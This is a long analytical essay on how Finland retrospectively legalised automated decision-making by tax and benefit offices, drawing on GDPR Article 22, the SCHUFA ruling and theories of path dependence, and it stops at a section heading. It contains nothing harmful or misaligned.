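# Legalising automated systems already in use: path dependence, early AI rules and reversibility

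## How practice came before law, and the three questions this raises

Tax and benefit offices in several countries used computers to decide individual cases for years before any statute permitted it. In Finland, the parliamentary ombudsman and the chancellor of justice, who oversee the administration, found that the practice had no basis in law. Parliament then passed a law to permit it, which took effect in May 2023. Sofia Heikkonen, Ida Koivisto and Riikka Koulu, legal scholars at the University of Helsinki, concluded that "the status quo has now been legitimised" in the Finland chapter of a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers.

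Normally a parliament decides whether the state should do something, and officials then do it. If officials are already using an automated system when parliament considers whether to permit it, refusal changes the status quo, because the state must switch off software that does daily work and find people to do that work instead. This raises questions about how free parliament's choice still is and how the resulting law affects later choices.

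Advanced AI raises a similar problem. Companies put powerful models on the market before most legislatures had written rules for them, and the first rules had to fit products that people were already using. Those rules mostly restrict private firms, whereas the Finnish statute gives permission to public offices.

### Automated decisions and the need for a legal basis

Automated decision-making here means that a computer makes an individual official decision without a person deciding the case. A tax assessment that software calculates and sends out is an example. Software that only suggests an outcome to an official usually is not, but European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that an official who routinely applies the computer's output, without any real influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. To count, the official must have the authority and competence to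 change the decision.

The software itself comes in two broad kinds. A rule-based system applies rules that people have written in advance. Heikkonen and colleagues give the example of an age limit for a benefit: the program takes the date of birth from the application, works out the applicant's age and compares it with the limit. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes that behaviour out as rules. The French tax authorities, for instance, use image recognition to look for undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, and no programmer had to spell out what a pool looks like from above. (That software finds properties worth checking, which is a step short of deciding a case.)

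Lawyers care about the difference between rule-based and learned systems because an official can compare a written rule with the statute behind it, while a learned system has no such text to compare. The Finnish legislation covers only rule-based systems, and under the general rules a person must still decide any case that calls for individual judgment. A statute can therefore legalise one technology and leave another uncovered, which matters for whether such laws steer what comes next.

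All this matters mainly because of the legality principle, under which a public authority may exercise power over people only where the law permits it. The statute that gives this permission is the authority's legal basis. The Finnish constitution states the principle explicitly. A private company, by contrast, may do whatever the law does not forbid.

One question is how explicit the permission must be. An office can argue that its power to assess taxes already includes the power to assess them by computer, much as it includes the power to use a calculator. The objection is that administrative procedure presupposes a human official who hears the applicant, weighs the circumstances and answers personally for mistakes. Once an office automates by internal decision, many of those rules no longer apply to anyone, though parliament never agreed to suspend them. The objection seems stronger than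 the office's argument where the software replaces the official altogether, but weaker where it only does the calculations.

The Finnish offices do not appear to have considered whether the law authorised them to automate. In Heikkonen and colleagues' reconstruction, they automated gradually to save work and money, reasoning that the technology was available and no law prohibited it. That reasoning suits a private company, but the legality principle requires a tax office to have a legal basis for what it does.

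### Why Article 22 creates demand for statutes

The European Union was a second source of pressure. Its main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly serious way. Such decisions plainly include tax bills and benefit refusals.

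A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains the three exceptions. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A tax office has no contract with the taxpayer, and consent means little when the authority will tax the person anyway, so a tax office needs authorisation by law. The authorising law must also contain suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, so parliament cannot simply declare the practice legal. In Finland, the safeguards include telling people that a computer made the decision and giving them a free way to challenge it.

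According to Heikkonen and colleagues, Article 22 of the GDPR and the overseers' investigations together prompted the Finnish lawmaking. They add that the GDPR gave lawyers a name for a practice that already existed, after which it was hard to ignore.

How much an office needs a statute depends on how one reads the article. If it gives each person a right that they have to invoke, an office may automate by default and pass the cases of those who object to an official. A statute is useful because it removes the option to object, but the system can run without it. If the article is a prohibition, every automated decision outside the exceptions is unlawful, whether or not anybody complains, and a tax office's entire system depends on the statute.

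For several years both readings had serious support. In their 2018 guidance, the data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, arguing that this protects people who never invoke a right. Supporters of the other reading pointed out that the text refers to a right, and argued that a general ban would extend into taxation and social benefits, which are largely the member states' responsibility. By one count, as many as half of the member states did not treat the article as a prohibition.

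In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU settled much of the dispute. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to meet payment commitments and supplies the score to lenders. In its press release, the court described such scoring as an automated individual decision "prohibited in principle" where clients such as banks give the score a determining role in granting credit. It left the administrative court in Wiesbaden to check whether German law contained a valid exception. The law firm Bristows concluded in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the prohibition applies without anyone having to invoke it.

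The judgment makes a statute more valuable to public offices and probably increases the number of systems that need one. If a score can itself be the decision, an office whose officials routinely sign off computed scores may be making automated decisions without calling them that. But the case was about private lending, and applying it to public administration takes some argument. It also cannot explain Finland's new rules, which had already been in force for seven months when the court ruled. The Finnish parliament legislated while the meaning of Article 22 was still unsettled, and Finland's constitution gave it a further reason to do so.

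The article may yet change. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments to EU data law, the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has been more cautious. Its April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. The compromise loosens the contract exception, which would help banks and insurers more than tax offices. It clarifies that a company need not show that only a fully automated process could have produced the decision.

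The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should have its own in February. The two sides can negotiate only after that, so the existing Article 22 still applies. Even if they eventually weaken it, national statutes that parliaments passed partly to satisfy it will stay in force.

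### The three questions

A law that outlives the pressure behind it is a simple case of what social scientists call path dependence, in which earlier steps change how difficult or likely later options are. The definition is deliberately weak, because almost every decision, including passing a statute, makes something else a little harder. Lock-in is the strong form, in which changing course has become prohibitively difficult. Much of the disagreement about early technology laws comes from people who have evidence for path dependence but draw conclusions that only lock-in would support.

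Retrospective legalisation means passing a statute that authorises a practice already in use without a clear legal basis. "Retrospective" here means that the law comes after the practice. The law may apply only to future decisions and does not necessarily validate earlier ones.

**Does the statute fix the course of the technology?** It might keep the existing system in use longer than it would otherwise have lasted, or it might shape what offices build afterwards, for instance by allowing rule-based systems and excluding machine learning. Evidence for an effect would be offices that drop or redesign projects because the law does not cover them, or similar offices that develop differently under narrow and broad laws. If parliaments routinely amended the law as soon as offices wanted something new, that would be evidence against an effect, because the law would be changing to suit the technology.

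**Does the statute remove later scepticism?** That depends on whose scepticism one means. Ombudsmen, courts and parliamentary committees may object that an authority is acting without a legal basis. A valid statute removes that objection by definition, so its disappearance is not evidence that anyone has come to trust the system. Members of the public may have different worries. They may think that a computer will miss what is unusual about their case, or they may want a person to talk to. A statute need not address those worries, and it could even draw attention to them, since people notified that a computer decided their case may not have known it before.

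Institutions also object to more than the missing legal basis. The Finnish overseers asked who would be personally liable for a wrong decision and whether people could understand how the office had reached it. A statute resolves such questions only if its drafters addressed them, and they may have done so poorly.

Researchers can test the law's effect on institutions by comparing what overseers and courts objected to before and after it. For public attitudes, better evidence would come from a survey repeated over time, or an experiment in which researchers tell some participants, chosen at random, that the law authorises the system. A fall in complaints is weak evidence on its own, because people may have come to accept the system or their lawyers may have told them that the law has removed their best argument.

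**Does the arrangement stay reversible?** Legally it nearly always does, because a parliament that passed an ordinary statute can repeal it. Whether it can be reversed in practice is harder to say, because an office that has automated for ten years may no longer have the staff or training to decide the same cases by hand, and applications keep arriving in the meantime. The best evidence comes from systems that were stopped, including how long it took, what it cost, and whether people or new software took over the work. If a parliament has never repealed its law, that proves little, because it may have been unable to or may have been content with the law.

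The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. A country's law could steer its technology firmly and still leave the public unconvinced, or a system that everyone accepts could be switched off next month.

### The missing comparison

The main obstacle to answering these questions is that a system that persists after a statute might have persisted without it. Measuring the law's effect means comparing the system's fate with the law to its fate without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens for any given system, so the other, the counterfactual, has to be estimated from other evidence.

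The effect credited to the statutes depends on the estimate of how many systems would have survived without them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90 out of 100 legalised systems are still running ten years later. If 85 would have carried on anyway, the statutes account for five of the 90. If courts would otherwise have shut down all but 30, the statutes account for 60.

Comparing legalised systems with others does not solve the problem, because parliaments do not choose at random which systems to legalise. They have most reason to legalise those that offices rely on heavily. Such systems would tend to last even without a statute, so the comparison makes statutes look more powerful than they are. But parliaments also legalise systems that are in legal trouble. The systems without a statute may then include many that nobody ever challenged, in which case the comparison makes statutes look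 weaker than they are. It is hard to say in general which distortion is larger.

The phrase "without the statute" is also somewhat vague. The alternative might be years of quiet toleration, a court order to stop, or a different statute with stricter conditions. People who say that a law entrenched a system usually assume a court would otherwise have stopped it, while those who say the law changed nothing usually assume the system would have been tolerated anyway.

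The Finnish case can support either view. The tax and benefit systems ran for years without a statute, which is good evidence that such systems can survive without one. But hardly anyone was questioning their legality then. Once the ombudsman had declared the tax authority's practice unlawful, continued toleration became a much less likely alternative to legislation, and parliament acted before anyone could find out what would have replaced it.

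## Theories and models of how a law could fix a technology's course

Any estimate of how the statute affected the Finnish systems depends on a theory of how a law could keep a technology in place. Economists and political scientists have proposed several such theories. The most influential began as a model of how people choose between competing machines and did not involve law.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

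Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from seeing a design in use and users learn from one another. Economists call this increasing returns. W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) models what happens when two such technologies compete to replace an older one. The better-known journal version came out in 1989.

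In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order. Each needs new equipment immediately, takes whichever technology is then worth more to them, and keeps it. Half initially prefer technology A and half prefer B. A technology's worth to an adopter is a starting value plus a fixed amount for each earlier adopter of that technology. An adopter who prefers B, with starting values of *a* for A and *b* for B, and who gains *s* from each earlier adopter, will therefore choose A once it leads by more than (*b* − *a*)/*s* adopters.

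As an illustration, suppose the adopters are public offices. One group values A at 10 and B at 8, the other values A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first every office follows its own preference, so A's lead over B moves up or down by one at random. Once A leads by more than 2, even the offices that originally preferred B find A more valuable. Every office then picks A, and because each choice extends A's lead, B never gets another adopter. B can take over in the same way. If indifferent offices stick with their original preference, one technology takes over after nine adoptions on average, and each is equally likely to do so.

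Now suppose parliament passes a statute that authorises A but not B, and the legal security makes A worth 3 more to every office. The group that preferred B now values A at 11 and B at 10, so both groups choose A from the start. If parliament repeals the statute after three adoptions, A loses the 3 from legal security but has gained 3 from those adoptions. The group that preferred B therefore still values A at 11, and both groups continue to choose A.

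A smaller advantage also matters if it comes early. The table shows the same example with statutes of different strengths, each in force from the beginning and never repealed.

| Value the statute adds to A | A's lead at which B's supporters switch | B's lead at which A's supporters switch | Chance that A takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 in 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 in 6 |
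| 3 | 0 (they choose A at once) | 6 | certain |

Correcting the outcome later takes a much larger bonus. If parliament changed its mind when A had four adopters, giving B the same bonus of 3 could still revive the competition. Once A had six, that bonus would be too small to win over a single office. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to a technology that has fallen behind achieve nothing, while large ones may drive out the leader instead of restoring a balance. A government that knows which technology it wants should support it at the outset. But a technology is easiest to steer before anyone understands its effects, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, so at that stage the government often does not know which one it wants.

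The example may understate the effect of repeal in public administration. It treats repeal as the loss of a bonus, which is realistic if authorities would go back to tolerating the system. But if courts enforce the legality principle, an office without a legal basis has to stop using the system, however useful it has become, so repeal works like a ban. The loss from a ban grows with adoption. After 20 adoptions, an office that has to take B instead of A loses 18 or 22, depending on its group. Parliament can still reverse course, but these losses may deter it.

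In Arthur's model, early events matter most, but retrospective legalisation comes late by definition. If A has already taken over, adding 3 to its value does not change anyone's choice. A late statute makes a difference only if something is threatening the technology, such as an ombudsman's finding that it is unlawful.

Several of the model's assumptions fit public offices badly. The offices are few, they can wait, and a ministry can order them all to buy the same thing. The result also depends on each new adoption continuing to add value. If only the first two adopters of each technology added value, A would never be worth more than 10 to the offices that prefer B, while B would always be worth at least 10 to them. Both technologies would survive, and repealing a statute that favoured A would send those offices back to B. Arthur acknowledges that technologies can share a market when the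 gains run out. Before applying the model to tax software, one would want to know whether each office's adoption helps the next office, and for how long.

### Increasing returns in government

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson uses "path dependence" only for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely. This is narrower than the general definition, but it does not require one option to win completely. Pierson argues that these processes are at least as common in politics as in markets, and harder to reverse in politics.

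Pierson illustrates this with an urn that contains one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw changes the share of one colour from a half to two thirds. By the time the urn holds 100 balls, another draw changes it by at most about one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but it can do so at almost any value. By analogy, a country's administration might end up with a stable mixture of automated and manual work that depends a lot on early accidents, and in which no technology has driven out the others.

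Arthur listed four conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning, coordination, and expectations that adapt to what others are likely to do. All four have plausible counterparts in an office that automates its decisions.

Set-up costs are probably the easiest to see. An office has to translate the statute into program rules, clean up its records and connect its databases before the computer can decide anything. Each further decision then costs very little, so the office gains by putting more cases through the same system. Pierson argues that the old investment is still producing benefits, whereas an alternative needs new investment before it produces any. This is his answer to economists, who would object that money already spent is no reason to carry on.

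Learning entrenches an automated system partly because staff lose the skill of deciding cases by hand as they get to know the system's faults and how to work around them. The gap between the two skills grows even if the software has not improved.

Coordination between agencies makes an automated system harder to reverse. If a benefits office takes income figures directly from the tax office's system, the tax office cannot go back to manual assessment without delaying benefits as well. Most of the disruption may fall on the benefits office, which will oppose the change. This effect should be stronger where several agencies rely on one register than where agencies exchange little data.

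A statute seems most likely to have an effect of its own through suppliers' expectations, because suppliers develop what they expect authorities to be able to buy. When a law covers only rule-based systems, as Finland's does, a supplier has less reason to build a machine-learning system for deciding tax cases. If suppliers hold back because they expect the law to stay the same, parliament may find no suitable product on the market a few years later and see no need to change the law.

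Politics also makes a law hard to change. Officials have to draft an amendment, ministries have to agree to it, and a majority has to give it time that could go to other business. Some of this difficulty is deliberate. Pierson draws on the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued that politicians make arrangements hard to reverse because they expect their opponents to hold office one day. Change is also difficult because voters notice the disruption before the advantages. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who did not want to spend political capital in 1981 on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

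Markets also have competition to correct bad systems, which public administration mostly lacks. A firm with a bad system may lose customers to a firm with a better one, but taxpayers cannot switch to another tax office. Public bodies could learn from their mistakes instead, but it is often hard to tell how well a public body is performing and which part of it is at fault. An automated system may help because it records what it does, provided somebody examines the records and can act on them.

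Pierson notes in a footnote that governments have an advantage over markets because they can order everyone to change at the same time. Britain's government used this power to introduce metric measurements, which separate firms could hardly have done. Pierson warns against making too much of the example, because the switch was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was coordination. Replacing an automated benefits system is a different problem, because a government that orders the system stopped must still find people to do the work.

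Pierson's evidence that organisations persist is only suggestive. He cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that for associations open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above the threshold a century or more later, which is impressive, but the other 30 had fallen below it. An association can also last because people still want what it offers, without any increasing returns, and the same may be true of software that has run for 20 years.

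Most of these mechanisms come from the software, which is the main difficulty in judging whether a statute fixes a technology's course. Set-up costs, learning and coordination between agencies were at work in Finland before parliament legislated. A statute can strengthen them by making further investment safer. Its more distinctive effects are that it creates expectations and that any departure from it requires an amendment. Both apply mainly to systems the statute leaves out, so such a law would probably influence what offices build next more than whether they keep what they have.

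### Path dependence in the law itself

Legal rules can also become harder to change for reasons internal to law. Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* distinguishes three forms of path dependence, taken from economics, biology and rational choice theory. The paper examines the common law, in which judges give weight to earlier decisions and must follow those of higher courts.

Hathaway describes three forms of path dependence in law. Increasing returns arise because each decision makes a similar one more likely next time. The evolutionary form describes law that changes in bursts but has to build on what already exists. Sequencing, which she takes from rational choice theory, means that the order in which people consider the alternatives can affect the result. She concludes that courts should consider relying less on precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful.

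Unlike a court departing from precedent, a parliament can repeal an act without explaining why its predecessor was wrong, so the increasing-returns argument does not carry over directly to statutes. It may still apply to how courts interpret them. If a statute allows automation only in cases that need no individual judgment, judges have to decide what that means, and later judges and programmers will build on their answers. After a dozen rulings, the phrase may be much less open to interpretation than it was when parliament chose it, though repeal would still remove both the statute and the interpretations built on it.

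Sequencing applies more easily to legislation. Suppose three parties of equal size are choosing between no automation, rule-based systems only, and a wider law that also allows machine learning. The cautious party prefers them in that order. The moderate party prefers the rule-based option, then the wider law, then no automation. The modernising party prefers the wider law, but would rather have no automation than pay for what it regards as outdated software. A majority then prefers no automation to rule-based systems, another prefers rule-based systems to the wider law, and a third prefers the wider law to no automation.

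Suppose a parliament has three options, and a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. If it votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left until last always wins. The order of the votes can therefore change the law even if no member changes their mind. Real parliaments may rarely be divided in quite this way, but a ministry that drafts its bill around the systems already in use has some control over which alternatives get a vote and when.

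John Bell, a comparative lawyer, argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for legal change depends on how many parts of the law rely on a particular approach. An authorisation of automated decisions in a single tax act would be fairly easy to remove. If rules on appeals, official liability and data exchange also assume that computers make decisions, parliament would have to revise them together. Counting the provisions that refer to the authorisation would give a rough measure of legal entrenchment, and a better one than the age of the statute.

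### Peterson's model of why automation is hard to undo

Arthur's adopters each make one choice, but an office that automates more and more of its own work faces a continuing problem, because people have to check the doubtful cases. Andrew Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (April 2026) includes this problem in a formal model of AI in public administration. Peterson argues more broadly that a later government with bad intentions could learn what an inherited checking procedure lets through and exploit it. The part of the model that deals with persistence also applies to well-meaning governments.

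The model starts from a limit, *x*·*q* ≤ *H*. Here *x* is the share of all cases that go through the automated process, *q* is the share of those cases that need additional human review, and *H* is the number of reviews people can carry out, as a share of all cases. An office with a million cases a year and enough staff for 50,000 reviews has an *H* of 5 per cent. If it automates 10 per cent of its cases, people can review half of those 100,000. If it automates all of them, people can review only 5 per cent. To keep reviewing half, the office would need enough staff for 500,000 reviews, ten times its current capacity.

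The office can adapt by making fewer cases count as doubtful. In Peterson's account, the software gives each case a score between 0 and 1. It passes cases above an upper threshold automatically and flags those below a lower one, and people review the rest. If scores were evenly spread, reviewers could at first take everything between 0.25 and 0.75. At full automation the range would shrink to 0.475 to 0.525, and a case with a score of 0.6 would pass without anyone seeing it. The office can also write standard rules for types of case that used to need individual attention. Either way, growth requires standardisation. Hiring reviewers would relax the limit but use up some of the savings that made automation attractive.

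Suppose a budget crisis pushes a government to expand automation quickly, and a later government, under less pressure, thinks the expansion went too far. Peterson assumes that the later government cannot change the scale of the system in the short run. It also wants to keep the records that make decisions easier to check. But it can undo some of the standardisation, for instance by separating procedures that several units share. Each step costs at least as much as the one before, and the same step costs more in a larger system. The government stops when the next step would cost more than it is worth.

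A made-up example shows why a government may stop early. Suppose eight steps would bring the system back to an acceptable level of risk, and each is worth 11 to the government. In a large system, the first step costs 2, the second 4, the third 6 and so on. The government stops after five steps because the sixth would cost 12. In a smaller system, where the steps cost 1, 2, 3 and so on, the eighth costs only 8, so the government completes the repair. Both governments have the same goal and calculate in the same way, but the large system stays partly as the crisis left it.

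This result depends heavily on two conditions. Peterson proves that repair will begin but remain incomplete if the first step is worth its cost and if, by the time the system would become acceptable again, another step would cost more than the most it could still be worth. The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. His text also describes the value of repair as falling as the work proceeds, but in his risk formula each step reduces risk by more than the last. The proof still holds because it assumes the cost condition directly. Partial rollback then depends on repair being expensive enough, which has to be established for real systems.

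The model is theoretical, and Peterson does not estimate any of its quantities. It predicts that after a crisis has driven an expansion, authorities will keep the records and reverse only part of the standardisation, especially where the system is large. Researchers could test this against the history of automated systems that governments have stopped. The model suits AI with uncertain output, which Peterson has in mind, better than rule-based systems. A system that applies an age limit, for example, produces no doubtful scores. It still needs people for exceptions and appeals, so the limit on reviewers may matter, but growth need not force standardisation because the software was standardised from the start.

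The law has a different role here than in Arthur's example. The argument about partial rollback does not depend on a statute having authorised the system, and repealing one would not make repair cheaper. But a statute could limit how large the system becomes. If it required a person to review at least 20 per cent of automated cases, the office with capacity for 50,000 reviews could automate no more than 250,000 of its million cases. To automate more, it would have to hire reviewers or ask parliament to relax the rule. Such a condition would do more to keep the arrangement reversible if it were imposed early than if it were imposed after the office had automated everything.

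### When persistence is a mistake

None of these models shows that a lasting technology is a bad one. The language of path dependence can suggest that it is, partly because scholars use the term so freely. Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observed that the concept had grown to include almost any process in which someone can find or claim evidence of increasing returns.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the theory, separated three degrees of path dependence in 1995. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but nobody is worse off for it. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be inferior, but people could not have known this when they made it. In the third degree, people make an inferior choice that they could have avoided, or fail to correct one when they still could. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that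 only third-degree path dependence is a real failure, and that markets make it rare.

Arthur's example can illustrate the difference between second- and third-degree path dependence. Suppose that B's value would have risen by 2 with each adopter, but the first three offices chose A and every later office followed. After ten adoptions, A is worth 18 or 20 to the next office, depending on its group. B would be worth 28 or 30 if the first ten offices had chosen it instead, but with no adopters B is worth only 8 or 10, so no office will try it. This is second-degree path dependence if nobody could have foreseen how fast B would improve, and third-degree if the finance ministry knew and could have paid a few offices to start with B. The adoption record is the same in both cases, so researchers cannot use it to tell which one applies.

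The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of a bad technology that survived. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that his machine's typing bars would jam less often. Remington made about a thousand of these typewriters, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. Arthur mentions a report that the Dvorak keyboard, from 1932, was 35 per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the evidence that Dvorak's layout was better at all, and people still argue about it. If the two layouts are about equally good, chance may have decided which one everyone uses, but the outcome is first-degree path dependence and users have lost nothing by it.

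The same challenge applies to statutes as well as typewriters. Someone who says that a statute locked in a poor system should be able to name the better one, show that it was available, and compare the gain with the cost of switching. An office may still use rule-based software from 2005 because it works well for simple tax cases. A newer system might be cheaper to run but not save enough to cover the cost of rebuilding every connection to other agencies. Keeping the old software would then be sensible, even though the choice is path-dependent.

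The claim that avoidable mistakes are rare is less convincing for government. It assumes that investors can profit by backing an option that is worse now but better in the long run. Pierson replies that this works only where market institutions such as patents and capital markets exist, and that political institutions have nothing equally effective. An investor cannot buy a badly run benefits office and replace its software, and a supplier with a better product still needs the same authority to buy it and the same parliament to permit it. This is a good reason to expect avoidable mistakes (third-degree path dependence) more often in administration than in business, but it does not identify any actual cases.

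Pierson also argues that the second degree is worth studying. A policymaker may be able to do little about an error that nobody could have foreseen, but someone explaining why two countries differ needs to know about it. The degrees also matter for judging parliaments, because one that in good faith authorised the only system it knew of made a different kind of decision from one that heard of a safer alternative and ignored it. Committee records and expert submissions can help distinguish the two cases, but the system's survival cannot.

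### Change under an unchanged law

In the models described so far, a law or technology either stays or is replaced. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen has criticised explanations of politics modelled on the QWERTY keyboard for making the first choice look too accidental and everything after it too rigid. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), she and James Mahoney described several ways institutions change gradually while seeming to stay in place. Layering, drift and conversion are the most relevant to laws on automation.

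Layering means adding new rules to old ones without removing them. A parliament might leave its law on rule-based systems alone and pass a separate act that allows machine learning in customs. If offices then set up their new projects under the second act, the first will cover a shrinking share of the administration's work. Reformers choose this method partly because it gives supporters of the first act no repeal to fight.

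Policy drift is a change in a law's effect caused by changed circumstances. For example, a statute might let a computer decide any application that needs no individual judgment. When parliament passes it, 30 per cent of applications qualify, because many arrive with incomplete papers. Ten years later, employers report wages electronically in a standard format, and 80 per cent qualify. Parliament has not amended the statute, but most applicants no longer deal with a person. Drift can also reduce automation, for example if more people have irregular incomes that the program's rules do not cover.

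Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose. An office might get permission to automate tax assessments so that refunds arrive sooner, and later interpret "assessment" to include penalties for late filing. Peterson adds that standardised procedures can make conversion easier, because offices differ less in how they read the rules. Many human officials have to be persuaded to adopt a new interpretation, and some will resist, whereas a software update can apply it to every case overnight.

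Mahoney and Thelen link these forms of change to how easily opponents can block a new text and how much freedom officials have in applying the old one. They expect layering where blocking is easy and officials have little freedom, drift where blocking is easy and officials have more freedom, and conversion where blocking is difficult and officials have freedom. Automation complicates the question of officials' freedom. Program code leaves individual case officers almost none, but the people who specify the code may have a good deal, and outsiders can find it hard to see how they use it.

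The text of a statute is therefore a poor measure of whether it has fixed a technology's course. A law that hasn't been amended in ten years may now authorise several times as many decisions as it did at first, and for different purposes. A parliament may also replace a law entirely while the same software continues to run under the new one. Researchers who want to know what a statute did to a technology have to track what share of cases the systems decide without a person, what kind of software they use and what officials use them for.

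## What Finland's lawmaking record shows

Finland's ministries, overseers and parliament published a detailed record of how the country legalised its automated decisions. The most useful document is bill HE 145/2022, the government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022). It lists the systems already in use, estimates what it would cost to do without them, and explains why the drafters rejected other kinds of law. But the government wanted the bill to pass, and most of the cost estimates come from authorities that wanted to keep their systems.

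### What the authorities had automated

The Tax Administration has made automated decisions since the 1990s. By the time of the bill it was issuing at least 14.5 million a year, including about 5 million income tax assessments for individuals and 4.8 million decisions on withholding tax rates. Its software sent returns that met certain programmed conditions to an official and decided the rest automatically.

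Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, produced even more automated outcomes, but about 40 million a year were reimbursements settled through pharmacies, for which customers normally received no written decision. Formal decisions were far fewer, with three large groups (unemployment allowance, student benefits and the ending of housing allowance) totalling about 400,000 a year. Kela's total can therefore differ about a hundredfold depending on whether it includes the pharmacy reimbursements.

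Other authorities had also automated decisions. The Transport and Communications Agency made nearly 13 million automated decisions a year, mostly on vehicle tax and registration. Customs made about 2.3 million decisions in 2019 and automated 91.5 per cent of them.

Finnish law explicitly permitted very little of this. One special act allowed automated decisions on certain forestry subsidies, and another on compensation for bank deposits. The Forest Centre granted about 9,000 subsidies under the first act in 2019, and the software could only approve applications. The Tax Administration made its millions of decisions, including unfavourable ones, without any such provision.

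The requirement for a statute also predates the GDPR. Until the end of 2018, the Personal Data Act of 1999 restricted fully automated decisions that assessed a person's characteristics, and generally required a statute for them. The tax office doesn't seem to have been concerned by this, perhaps because calculating someone's tax is not obviously an assessment of their characteristics.

### The first attempts to legalise automation

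In Finland, which has no constitutional court, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee checks in advance whether bills are compatible with the constitution. In 2018 and 2019 the government proposed four bills that would have authorised automated decisions in particular fields. The committee objected to all four, in opinions PeVL 62/2018 and PeVL 7/2019 on immigration, PeVL 70/2018 on patient insurance and PeVL 78/2018 on social security and insurance.

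The committee disliked provisions like the one in the first immigration bill, which would have let the Immigration Service decide any case in its system by computer unless the nature or extent of the case, equal treatment, the interests of a child or "another special reason" required otherwise. The committee wanted the law to specify how the service would select cases for automation. It said the patient insurance and social security bills could pass as ordinary laws only if their wording was made more precise. The government dropped the provisions on automation.

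The committee also had a broader objection, that automation raised questions Finland's general administrative laws did not answer, such as which official would be liable for a computer's decision. It called for a study of these questions, and in PeVL 7/2019 it told the government to stop proposing rules for individual fields in the meantime.

These opinions are evidence that parliament does not simply approve whatever officials have already built. The committee blocked the quickest form of legalisation and probably delayed a law by several years. But it was reviewing bills and had no power over software already in use, so that software kept running while the ministries looked for a better legal form.

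### The overseers' findings

Finland's two supreme overseers of legality were examining those systems at the same time. The Chancellor of Justice opened an inquiry into Kela on his own initiative in September 2019 (Chancellor of Justice, 2020).

On 20 November 2019, Deputy Ombudsman Maija Sakslin found the Tax Administration's automated procedure unlawful, in case EOAK/3379/2018. No appropriate and precise legislation supported it, and she held that such legislation had to secure good administration, legal protection and officials' liability. She also thought it regrettable that the authority had automated so widely without first investigating whether it needed a statute. She reminded the ministries of her decision in her statements on the draft general bill (May 2022) and on a separate tax and customs draft (July 2022).

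On 20 April 2021, the Chancellor found that Kela was making some decisions by automated processing alone, without the legal basis that section 80 of the constitution and Article 22 of the GDPR required (OKV/131/70/2020). He expected the planned general law to solve part of the problem, but warned that Kela might also need its own legislation.

In another of his cases, OKV/138/10/2020, an employment office's system automatically issued a statement about a person's entitlement to unemployment benefit, although the person was not an unemployed jobseeker and had not applied for any benefit. The Chancellor concluded that the conditions for issuing a statement were not met, and asked the agency responsible for the system to assess whether it was fit for purpose. A general permission to automate would not have prevented this mistake.

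None of these findings switched a system off. The overseers can criticise an authority and prosecute its officials, but they cannot annul its decisions. Almost three and a half years passed between the Deputy Ombudsman's finding and the new law. At a rate of 14.5 million a year, the Tax Administration would have issued about 50 million decisions in that time.

### What it would have cost to stop

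The government rejected the option of leaving automation unregulated because doing so would put the authorities in an untenable legal position. It also cited the Tax Administration's estimate that giving up automation would permanently require about 2,000 more staff, at a cost of at least €110 million a year.

That estimate doesn't look inflated. If 2,000 people had to make 14.5 million decisions, each would make about 7,250 a year, or roughly 33 per working day. Each decision would take about 13 minutes and cost the authority about €7.60.

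Kela's figures suggest that manual work could cost more. Kela put the cost of a manual decision on student aid at €52.96 and assumed that an automated one cost half as much, a saving of about €26 per decision. If manual tax decisions cost that much extra, the Tax Administration would need about €380 million a year. On the other hand, both authorities assumed they would keep making the same decisions by hand. Their estimates leave out the possibility that simpler tax or benefit rules might reduce the work.

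Legalising the systems was much cheaper. The government expected state authorities to spend €10–12 million in 2023 and 2024 on making their systems meet the new requirements, and about €6 million a year to maintain them. Even the low estimate for the Tax Administration alone was 18 times that annual maintenance cost. The government also said that authorities could not in practice reduce automation without a long transition period. This is good evidence of path dependence but does not establish lock-in.

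### How the drafters fitted the law to existing systems

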